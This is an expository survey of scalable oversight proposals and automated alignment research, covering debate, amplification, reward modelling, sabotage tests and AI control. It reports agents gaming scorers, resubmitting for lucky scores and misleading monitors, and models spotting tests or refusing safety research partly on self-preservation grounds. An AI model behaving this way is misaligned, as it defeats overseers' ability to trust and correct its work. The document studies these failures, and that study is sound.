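Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker model can keep a stronger one in check. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means about a 91% chance of winning. A public ranking of chatbots provided each model's general rating. The researchers then measured separately how well models performed as overseers and as opponents in four games:

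- **Mafia:** five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate:** the judge is the overseer, and the debaters are its opponents.
- **Backdoor Code:** an overseer inspects a program for hidden malicious behaviour.
- **Wargames:** an overseer tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping, while another model decides what happens.

In Debate, more capable judges did better and more capable debaters gained no advantage. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped attackers more than overseers. The stronger attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked, but were no better at hiding them.

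Engels and colleagues used these results to model a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate rate is hardly better than chance, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

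One reply is to use smaller steps in the chain, so that each overseer is almost as capable as the model it checks. The table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to a total gap of 800 points, assuming that extra ability helps overseers and their opponents equally.

| Overseer's chance against an equally capable model | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
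| 91% | 9% | 25% | 33% | 23% |
| 99% | 50% | 83% | 88% | 85% |

Small steps help a great deal if the overseer has a large advantage over an equally capable model. Without that advantage, each extra step only adds another chance to fail. Even in the bottom row, ten steps do slightly worse than four, because every step carries some risk however small the gap. So the reply works only for tasks where catching a fault is much easier than getting one past the overseer.

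The games differ from recursive reward modelling in important ways. The models deceived because their prompts told them to, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Engels and colleagues also tested single steps and treated the steps of a chain as independent, though a real fault could persist through later steps or be corrected by them. One missed attack loses a game, whereas a reward model learns from many judgments and can tolerate some random mistakes. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often recursive reward modelling would fail, but they show that adding steps can make a chain less reliable.

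### Can human spot checks stop errors from compounding?

People could also check a random sample of outputs at every level. Suppose that 1% of outputs contain a fault that the helpers miss, and people check 300 outputs. If they always recognise the fault, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If they recognise it 37% of the time, as often as Shi and colleagues' unassisted groups corrected Sonnet, the chance falls to 67%. At 21%, the rate with Sonnet's help, it is 47%. These figures assume that each check is an independent chance to notice the fault. Checking more outputs won't help if nobody can recognise the fault.

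Spot checks therefore work better when people judge an output before seeing the helper's opinion. At the upper levels, though, people need the helpers because they can't judge the outputs alone. They could focus on the cases where a model is least confident, which worked for Jain and colleagues. But Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between human and AI answers, and on average these did no better than relying on whichever source was more accurate.

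People can partly avoid this problem by planting faults, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did. In the example of the flawed report, they could copy some test scenarios into the training data and check whether the helpers report the leak. They would know the right answer without judging the whole report. This measures whether helpers find and report such faults, provided the helpers don't recognise the test and behave differently. It works only for faults that people know how to create, and a person who doesn't realise that a set of test scenarios is unrepresentative can't plant that fault.

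## Must the first AI alignment researchers be free of scheming?

Recursive reward modelling helps people judge a model's outputs. In AI-run alignment research, agents gather the evidence that developers use to decide whether the next model is safe, and in later stages they also write the safety assessment. The common assumption that the first of these agents must not be scheming is stricter than necessary for some of the work, because developers can use results they can check, whatever the agent's motives. It is also not enough to make the work trustworthy, because an agent with no hidden objective can still produce a convincing report that a dangerous model is safe.

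### From one generation to the next

Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Developers start with Agent 0, which they have judged not to be scheming. Many copies of it work with human researchers on aligning Agent 1, and together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy Agent 1, and its copies join the research on Agent 2. The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, so that the predecessor can do the research needed to align it.

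The assessment has to show a low risk of scheming and be calibrated, so that if developers gave many models a 1% chance of scheming, about 1% of them would turn out to be schemers. If Agent 1 will do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate how well people can judge that research. Even with an honest Agent 1, developers could not assess Agent 2 if nobody could evaluate Agent 1's work.

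At first, people set the targets and write the assessments, while agents run experiments, build test scenarios and monitor other models. Later, the agents propose their own research programmes and measures of alignment, and draft assessments using concepts that may be unfamiliar to people. Bowkis and colleagues compare people at that stage to a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

Earlier versions of the plan differ mainly in how much human supervision remains. In 2022, Jan Leike proposed a "minimum viable product" for alignment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) takes this to mean AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. OpenAI's 2023 programme aimed for AI at a roughly human level. According to Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer's 2025 proposal sets a stricter standard by requiring an AI that developers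 trust enough to replace human researchers.

Under Carlsmith's own standard, people can keep reviewing the work, perhaps stepping in only when they find a problem. He uses "hand-off" for the later stage when people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. Before hand-off, a human reviewer might still catch sabotage that the other agents missed.

Carlsmith argues that this intermediate goal can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), because an aligned superintelligence would meet the same standard. The argument doesn't show that the goal is much easier. But Carlsmith doubts that almost all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence lies in reaching it, because he expects superintelligence to bring further problems.

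### How much of the plan already exists

Transformer reports that current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description and some supervision. This is the first of four levels of automation that Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton describe. At this level, algorithms written by people automate parts of many tasks.

The nearest thing to one agent aligning its successor is an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic usually gives its models. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set used only about 2,400 examples and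 brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had the full training.

In this experiment, a weaker model did much of the work of improving a stronger one. But the researchers chose the ten kinds of misbehaviour to correct and the audit that measured them, and Sonnet 5 could supply only data, not new training methods. Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not directly apply to the model's overall alignment. Sonnet 5 also did not have to decide whether its successor was safe to deploy, the step in the plan where a mistake would do the most harm.

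### Judging the output and trusting the process

A reader can evaluate a physics textbook by working through its claims, or by looking at who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. Carlsmith calls the first approach output-focused and the second process-focused, and says most real judgments mix the two. A manager's code review might catch any bug a programmer made by accident but miss one deliberately hidden. The review is still good enough if the manager has other reasons to believe the programmer isn't hiding bugs.

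In the example of the flawed report on deception, a reviewer can find a leak by comparing the test scenarios with the training data, without trusting the agent. But a reviewer who can't tell whether the scenarios resemble the model's real work has to trust the agent to have chosen them honestly and well. If the agent isn't scheming, it will have chosen them honestly, but it may still have chosen badly.

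Freedom from scheming is not strictly necessary where people can check the output. Carlsmith writes that to use scheming agents, developers would need checks strong enough to rule out sabotage, ways to make the agents do their best work, and barriers to stop them from taking other dangerous actions, such as manipulating staff or copying themselves out of the company's computers. He thinks the idea "should scare us" and that developers heading this way should look for a different plan first. If they do use scheming agents, he thinks they should do so only temporarily, and aim for research that lets them rule out scheming in later models.

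Checks that catch honest mistakes may not be strong enough to catch sabotage. A model that only wants a good score has no reason to care whether a fault is found after grading, whereas a saboteur wants it to stay hidden long afterwards. Human reviewers have a good record in physics and biology, but they have rarely faced colleagues trying to ruin the field. Even perfect checking only rejects bad work, so a scheming agent could still submit sound but mediocre research and withhold its best ideas.

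The first AI alignment researchers may not be schemers. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were actively scheming, and he expected the first capable research agents to resemble them if those agents arrived soon. Scheming also requires long-term goals, planning and an understanding of one's own situation, and an agent that runs one experiment at a time may not need all of these. Some people believe instead that any AI able to do science at the level of top humans would start to reflect on what it really wants and then turn against its developers. Carlsmith replies that this view implies strong predictions about which kinds of science non-scheming models can't do, which would be proved wrong if such models did that science.

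How hard it is to rule out scheming also depends on the definition. Some definitions cover only models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Bowkis and colleagues use a broader definition, which makes scheming harder to rule out.

### Which research can people check?

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, divides the work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to aim for. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular model more aligned, for example by auditing its training data. The table applies this division to the question of trust.

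| Kind of work | Example | How people can check it | What they still have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Finding a training method that lowers a model's rate of deception | Repeat the experiment and try the method on new data | That the agent has not left out unfavourable results |
| Conceptual | Deciding what a test for deception should measure | Think through the argument and look for objections | Most of the judgment, because no experiment settles it |
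| Direct | Removing harmful examples from the next model's training data | Test the resulting model | That the changes have no effects outside the tests |

Empirical work is the easiest to check, and Cotton-Barratt expects it to come first because it needs almost the same skills as research on making AI more capable. He counts benchmark design as conceptual work, although researchers now usually do it alongside empirical work. An agent may be very good at raising a benchmark score, but whether the score is meaningful depends on conceptual work, which has no reliable signal of progress.

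Carlsmith gives a historical reason for the same division. Physicists and biologists can settle disputes with experiments and proofs, and have made clear progress, while people working on philosophy or forecasting the distant future mostly argue and continue to disagree. He cautiously expects that developers can reach his minimum viable product without major conceptual advances, mostly by doing much more of today's empirical research. But he accepts that someone still has to combine the evidence into a safety assessment, and that this work is partly conceptual.

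Direct alignment work could eventually depend on a model's motives more than either kind of research does. Cotton-Barratt imagines a model that reflects on each change to itself and accepts those that would make it better aligned. The model must already care about being aligned and be honest with itself for this to work, so having no hidden objective would not be enough.

### Automated researchers on measurable problems

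Two Anthropic studies show how well agents can do when there is a score to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This problem imitates people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

The score is the performance gap recovered:

(new method − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher).

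If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 70% scores 0.5. On the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

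The comparison overstates the agents' ability, because they could invent new methods while the researchers tuned old ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect practising on the test. Results on other tasks are more informative. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, according to a passage from Anthropic quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 454*. Another of their methods worked for mathematics and failed for programming. When Wen and colleagues used one of the leading methods to train Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they had not adapted the method well enough.

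Chen and colleagues widened the range to ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and invented facts. Teams of five Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods to correct one failure at a time in small open models. A method scored well only if it improved results on every one of several benchmarks, and the researchers disqualified it if the model got significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the leading method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

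The researchers then paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each person had up to eight hours but could not test an idea and revise it. The agents also tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, which inflates their score because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a typical random error of two points, the top one would score about five points above its true value. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between agents and people. They suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine them.

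Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results. This could mean that the agents no longer need direction from experienced researchers, but only on problems where a benchmark already measures progress. Chen and colleagues note that agents have no score to improve if a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for it.

### Cheating without scheming

The agents in both studies also cheated, although nothing suggests they had a hidden long-term objective. Wen and colleagues had removed the correct answers from the agents' computers, but some agents recovered them by submitting two sets of predictions that differed in one answer and seeing which scored higher. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak teacher irrelevant. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often the right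 one.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in several hundred hours of work. The shortcuts on mathematics and programming also worked on the harder problems the researchers had set aside to test whether a method was sound. Wen and colleagues concluded that others should test such methods on entirely new data sets.

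Chen and colleagues added more safeguards. Before each experiment, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the paper described the code accurately. After the experiments, a further monitor searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. In 26, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it had built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. One agent planned to include something close to a benchmark question and wrote, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

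None of the methods that the researchers reported as their best came from cheating. But the 39 cases are only those the monitor found, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The eight attempts to mislead a reviewer also show how hard it is to say what counts as scheming. They were covert and deliberate, but as far as anyone can tell, the agents were only pursuing a better score on the current task. A developer could correctly judge that an agent has no hidden long-term objective and still receive a research report that misdescribes its method.

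### What clean sabotage tests can show

Developers need evidence that an AI agent won't sabotage its research before they rely on work they can't fully check. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI for such sabotage at the UK's AI Security Institute. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and worked on changing or monitoring the behaviour of an AI model, sometimes itself. For example, it might have to write training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. Another model played the user, simulated the computer system and tried to tempt the assistant into doing the job badly.

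The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. The four models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, all older than the Opus 4.8 agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Such a result is weaker evidence if models can recognise a test. When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary programming tasks through their simulation, the models could barely tell the records from those of real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios much more easily, because the work was unusually sensitive. Without being asked, Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For the Opus 4.5 preview, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

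How much a clean test result should reassure developers depends on how often the tests would catch a scheming model. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming. If the tests would catch a scheming model 80% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would catch it only 10% of the time, because it would usually recognise the tests and behave well, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth for current models.

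The models often mentioned that they might be in a test but later reasoned as if the situation were real. Souly and colleagues point out that if sensitive work makes a model suspect a test, real work of the same kind should make it equally suspicious, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour in real work. This argument fails for a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, a possibility they list among the limits of their tests.

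In the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to do safety research. One reason they gave was that a model's wish to preserve itself is sometimes valid. Developers might welcome some of the other reasons, such as that an AI should not help to train itself without human approval. Sonnet 4.5 also declined to help format text for the institute's study because it objected to research involving deception. Open refusal is a different problem from scheming, and people can respond to it. But if the agents refuse to work on making models easier to correct, the plan loses some of its most important labour.

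### How the plan can fail without scheming

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three ways the plan could fail. A scheming Agent 0 could sabotage the research. People and honest agents might fail to find a way to align the next agent, in which case developers would at least know that they had failed. Or the research might contain serious errors that nobody notices, leaving developers confident that they have succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on this last danger because it remains even when the agents are honest and capable.

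The risk of a mistaken safety assessment arises from tasks that are hard to supervise, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies for a much larger one. Other sciences have recovered from long periods of mistaken consensus. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Alignment researchers may not get such a correction in time, because the evidence that a safety assessment was wrong could be the deployed model causing serious harm.

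Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to see than errors in human research, partly because developers train agents on human approval. Suppose an agent makes ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones in every 100 reports, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch half of all errors. If training on their verdicts removes the same share of each kind, one obvious error and nine subtle ones remain, and reviewers catch only 18% of these. The research has improved, but review now removes fewer than two errors per 100 reports instead of ten. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than comparable human research. In this example, that would happen only if the agent made more subtle errors than people do, or if training made its errors harder to spot.

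Agents may well make errors that people wouldn't, like the file name that revealed a test. They also produce far more research than people, so reviewers may have to hurry. Developers could ask an agent to pick out the most important papers, but then they would have to trust its judgment. The papers may also share hidden assumptions, which would make the combined evidence weaker than it looks. And once agents invent their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure affects all the later work that relies on it.

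The arguments themselves may eventually become too difficult for people to follow. That has not happened yet in the experiments. Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' ideas, and verifying them took far less time than coming up with them would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest training agents to explain their work clearly.

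The publication Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 have found glaring problems in its work that the model had not mentioned but identified immediately when asked. Asking helps when people suspect that something is wrong and know roughly what to ask, but on a hard-to-supervise task they may have no reason to suspect anything.

### Would better checking arrive in time?

Carlsmith argues that people often have to examine an AI's alignment research more closely than a colleague's to be equally confident in it. They usually have good evidence that a colleague was trying to get the work right, but they often lack such evidence about an AI. Carlsmith is responding to an argument that could be used against Bowkis and colleagues. According to that argument, people already evaluate alignment research, and if human researchers could solve the problem without AI, they would have to be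 able to recognise the solution, so they should also recognise it when an AI writes it.

Another reply appeals to economic incentives. Companies want AI to develop drugs and business strategies, and in those fields too they need to tell good work from work that only looks good. They will spend heavily on the problem, and alignment researchers can use whatever they find. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but sees limits. A company can try again if a mistake in ordinary AI development wastes a training run, but it might not get another chance after a mistake in a safety assessment. The solutions could also come too late if companies automate AI development first and turn to biology only when their models are much more powerful.

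Carlsmith puts most weight on the order in which agents take over the work. Agents could first do a lot of empirical research, which people can check, and use it to find better ways of checking everything else. For example, they might keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them. They could also train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still mark. Its results would be evidence of how it would do on problems that nobody can mark.

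Because of that last method, the plan needs models to be free of scheming for a second reason, besides preventing sabotage. If a model isn't trying to mislead anyone, its behaviour on tasks that people can mark is some guide to its behaviour on tasks they can't. A scheming model could deliberately do well on the tasks people can mark, so its results there would be little guide to its behaviour on the rest.

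Bowkis and colleagues agree that researchers should study how skills carry over from easier tasks to harder ones, but they object that the final step is always untested. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may become excellent at predicting their results and still design poor tests. Developers couldn't tell whether the skill had carried over, because they have neither a reliable theory of how models generalise nor a way to judge the new tests directly.

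The two sides recommend similar experiments. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, and research projects completed too recently for the agent to have seen the results. They also suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with an agent's help, tries to find them. They disagree with Carlsmith about how much success would prove. In all of these experiments, somebody knows the right answer and can say whether the method worked, but nobody knows the right answer when developers have to decide whether the evidence about a new model is strong enough to justify deploying it.

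## Which assumptions about tasks and people do the proposals share?

All four proposals need some form of checking to be easier than doing the work. For debate, refuting a lie has to be easier than telling one that survives. For amplification, combining sub-answers has to be easier than answering the question directly. Recursive reward modelling needs evaluating a result to be easier than producing it, and AI-run alignment research needs reviewing research to be easier than doing it. A task can satisfy one of these conditions and fail another. All four proposals also ultimately depend on people answering some questions themselves, so they are exposed to the same human errors.

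### Checking and doing

Jan Leike distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the assumption that people can evaluate plans for aligning AI. In the strong version, people without help can tell good plans from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If that were true, RLHF should in principle be enough to train the first useful AI alignment researchers, without debate or helper models. Leike thinks the strong version is probably false. In the weak version, people with AI help are better at evaluating such plans than at producing them.

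He adds that accepting bad work matters much more than rejecting good work, because developers can make up for rejections by generating more. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 plans are good. Reviewers who accept 20% of the good plans and 0.1% of the bad ones end up with 20 good plans and about one bad one. Reviewers who accept 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones end up with 90 of each, so half the plans they approve are bad.

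When AI judges make mistakes, they tend to approve wrong answers, which is more harmful than rejecting right ones. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models, task and format that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, at least 70% of the judge's errors were approvals of wrong answers.

Checking also gets harder when the model producing the work has trained against the checker. Kenton and colleagues note that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar problem in models that train on their own judgments, because a model shown an answer can't reliably tell whether it is right. A completed sudoku is easy to check whoever filled it in, since any grid that breaks no rule is correct. But a research report can be wrong without breaking any visible rule, and a model trained on reviewers' verdicts learns which wrong reports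 get approved. The proposals therefore need checking to stay easier than doing the work, even after the model has learned what gets past the checker.

### When does one version of the claim imply another?

If every kind of result were easier for people to evaluate than to produce, research would be too. But what is true of research may not be true of other results, so evidence that alignment research is hard to review doesn't count against using recursive reward modelling for tasks such as writing short programs.

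Debate and recursive reward modelling partly overlap. In one example from Leike, the new agent proposes a plan, a helper names the plan's greatest weakness, and a person decides whether the plan passes. If the agent wins when the plan passes and the helper wins when it fails, the setup is very close to a debate with one statement and one reply. But people can also evaluate a result without refuting anything. For example, they can time a program and see that it is too slow, even if nobody can find the line responsible.

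Amplification resembles the other proposals, but it needs tasks that can be split into easier parts rather than answers that are easier to check than to produce. This is because combining sub-answers is part of doing the work, and nobody checks a finished answer. For example, a person working alone can only check the claimed total of a million numbers by adding them up again, so checking is no easier than doing. But the sum can be split into smaller sums, which is all that amplification needs. By contrast, a person can check a finished sudoku in a minute, but being able to check it doesn't give them a way to split the puzzle into easier parts.

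Debate can also handle the long sum. It relies on the same splits as amplification, but a debater uses them to point to the half where the opponent's subtotal is wrong.

### One path through the tree

According to Buhl and colleagues, debaters usually follow a single branch of a problem, and people judge only the sub-problem at the end. Amplification is meant to produce the answer a person would reach by working through every branch. A proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues about how many judgments debate requires shows why one branch can be enough.

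Suppose a research report is sound only if all its main claims hold. A claim holds if at least one line of evidence supports it, a line of evidence is good only if all its assumptions are true, and so on down to leaf questions. Alice says the report is unsound and Bob says it is sound. Alice names a main claim that she thinks fails. Bob names the evidence that he thinks supports it, and Alice names an assumption of that evidence that she thinks is false. They continue until they reach a leaf question, which the judge answers.

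If the report is unsound, some main claim fails, and Alice can name it. None of the evidence for that claim is good, so whatever Bob picks has a false assumption that Alice can name next. She can continue this way until they reach a leaf. If the report is sound, Bob can always pick good evidence for whatever Alice names. With perfect play, the answer at that one leaf therefore gives the same verdict as the whole tree.

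A tree of questions with two options at each of 20 levels has 1,048,576 leaf questions. In a debate, the judge reads 21 bits, made up of the debaters' 20 choices and one leaf answer. Working through the whole tree means answering every leaf question and combining the answers in almost as many steps. Amplification avoids writing out the tree by training on one split at a time, but it still defines the correct answer as the one the full tree would give.

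When a faithful tree exists, the two methods therefore have the same target answer, but they differ in how much each model has to know. Alice can name the right claim at the start only if she knows how the leaf questions below it turn out, and the proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power for this. A copy in an amplification team only has to answer its own subquestion, using what it learned in earlier rounds.

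Amplification and debate also differ when the tree leaves something out. If nobody has listed a leak of test scenarios among the things that could make the report unsound, an amplification team never looks for one. In a debate held in ordinary language, Alice can object that the list is incomplete, and she has a reason to, since the objection could win her the debate. The formal proof doesn't allow this objection, because both sides accept the tree from the start.

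### How many judgments do people have to make?

Twenty-one bits is close to the minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an answer depends on all n of its inputs, a judge has to read at least log<sub>2</sub>(n) bits, or about 20 for a million inputs. Letting the judge use random numbers makes little difference. Most of these bits direct the judge to the right place, and only the last answers a question about the subject itself.

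People who check a model's work without an opposing debater may have to make far more judgments. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts, such as a speaker booked in two rooms at once. Suppose the schedule has to meet 1,000 requirements and breaks exactly one. An organiser who picks requirements at random has to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding the conflict. If a debater knew where the conflict was and pointed to it, the organiser would need only one check.

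Zhang and colleagues also show that extra checks make it harder for correct work to pass, because their procedure rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, a faultless schedule has about one chance in 14,000 of passing all 950. A sensible organiser would repeat a failed check before rejecting the schedule, but this helps only if they don't make the same mistake again.

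The 21-bit figure assumes that the judge's answers are exact. When human judgments are uncertain, as in the caffeine example, doubly-efficient debate may need millions of samples to settle one challenge. The proof also doesn't cover recursive reward modelling, where people's judgments train a reward model and the number of judgments needed depends on how well that model generalises. In AI-run alignment research, the number depends on how much of the agents' output people decide to read.

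### Knowing something without having an argument for it

A model may give reliable answers that it can't support with any argument people could check. For example, a model trained on millions of medical records might usually be right about which patients will soon get worse. But if its predictions rely on a faint pattern across hundreds of measurements, no short list of symptoms can explain them.

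In a debate, this model can offer little argument for its prediction, and an opponent with a textbook argument that the patient is stable will probably win. Training would then teach the model to give the answer it can defend, even when it has good evidence for another. In amplification, a doctor might split the question into subquestions about temperature, blood pressure and medical history. The copies could answer each one correctly, and the team would still miss the pattern. The doctor could ask a copy for its overall impression, but that repeats the original question, and training pushes the copy's answer to that question towards the team's answer.

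Recursive reward modelling depends less on helpers explaining what they know, because a helper can give a treatment plan a low mark without saying why. Saunders and colleagues found something like this on a small scale, when a model's bare verdicts on summaries led to better choices than its written criticisms. People still need a reason to believe the helper. In medicine, they can compare its past predictions with what happened to the patients, but for alignment, Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely deploy an advanced model in a dangerous situation to see whether it behaves badly.

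A related difficulty is obfuscated arguments, where a model can detect that an argument is wrong but can't locate the flaw. Barnes and Christiano found the problem in debates, where a dishonest debater can exploit it, but an amplification team could run into it even if all its members are honest. If the team divides up the search for factors of a large number, every copy may truthfully report that it found none in its range and that there probably aren't any. The team could then conclude that the number is prime. If another copy runs a primality test and disagrees, the person has two conflicting results and can't find the mistake in either. In recursive reward modelling, a helper rewarded for pointing out specific flaws earns no reward for reporting that there must be a flaw somewhere.

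Prover-estimator debate deals with this by rewarding Alice only for finding a subclaim on which Bob's estimate is wrong. The other two proposals have no opponent whose estimates could be challenged in this way. A team could pass probabilities up the tree instead of plain answers, but it would then have to know how the answers depend on each other. According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing scheme handles that well.

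Leike found it hard to see why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds. He thought there was never good reason to believe that debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling would scale indefinitely. He also did not expect the problem to be a big obstacle for a while on some of the tasks he cared about most, including alignment research. If he is right, the methods only have to work until AI systems can take over the search for better ones.

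That is a reasonable answer to anyone who hoped that one of these methods would work at every level of ability. But it depends heavily on alignment research being an easier case, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of it is among the hardest work to supervise. Leike is less hopeful about philosophical questions, where he isn't sure that evaluating an answer is always easier than producing one, but he expects that preventing the worst outcomes will require solving few new philosophical problems.

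### The questions that people answer themselves

The UK's AI Security Institute describes the general idea of scalable oversight as reducing harder problems to easier ones where people's judgment is reliable. Every proposal therefore reaches a point where somebody has to answer a question without further help. People judge the final small claim in debate, answer the leaf questions in amplification and evaluate the tasks at the bottom of the chain in recursive reward modelling. In AI-run research, they have to decide at the outset what counts as evidence of safety. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), argue that researchers have hardly examined how such judgments work, although alignment training depends on them at every stage.

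The theory of debate does not examine them either. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* models human judgment as a function that returns yes or no for each question. Zhang and colleagues note that such proofs treat human answers as correct by definition. If people are wrong about a leaf question, the debate can work as designed and still produce the wrong answer.

Bowkis and colleagues object that one person may be unable to judge every part of a task correctly. This objection applies to all three older proposals, but splitting a task can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

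How much easier the parts of a task must be to judge than the whole depends on the proposal. Suppose that a person judges a complete safety assessment correctly 60% of the time and any one part of it correctly 90% of the time, and that the verdict is right only if every part is. If an amplification team splits the assessment into three parts and the errors are independent, the verdict is right 73% of the time. With five parts, it is right 59% of the time, slightly less often than without splitting. Amplification therefore needs parts that are much easier than the whole. In a debate, the person judges only one part and is right 90% of the time, provided the debaters have led the person to the part that matters.

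An early experiment gives some reason to be cautious about judging the parts of an argument separately. In 2020, Saunders and others showed each judge only one step. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges could identify some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Random and systematic mistakes

If a human judge votes several times on each question, taking the majority verdict can correct random errors, but not errors the judge makes every time. The table shows how often the majority verdict is wrong for a judge who votes wrongly at random 10% of the time and for one who is always wrong about the same 10% of questions.

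| Votes on each question | Judge who errs at random | Judge who is always wrong on the same questions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 10% |

Random labelling errors do less harm in training than consistent ones. Image classifiers can learn to read handwritten digits quite well from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one. But if the people labelling the data always mistook a certain style of 7 for a 1, the classifier would learn the same mistake.

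In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) models people as a source of partly random answers and asks whether the procedure that consults them is safe. He sets separate requirements for random and systematic errors. The procedure can average out random errors by asking people often enough, but it must also be safe when they are consistently wrong. Designers can influence these consistent errors by choosing when to ask people, how to train the judges and whether to show them counterarguments. In a comment, Wei Dai asked how designers should decide what error rate to allow for. This is hard to answer because nobody can measure people's error rate on questions whose answers nobody knows.

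People's errors seem to be partly systematic. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analyses the reasons human judges gave for their verdicts. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but no line of reasoning protected judges from the biases under study. Judges who remarked that an argument was playing on a bias were no more accurate than those who didn't, which suggests that the simplest remedy, warning judges about such tricks, may not work.

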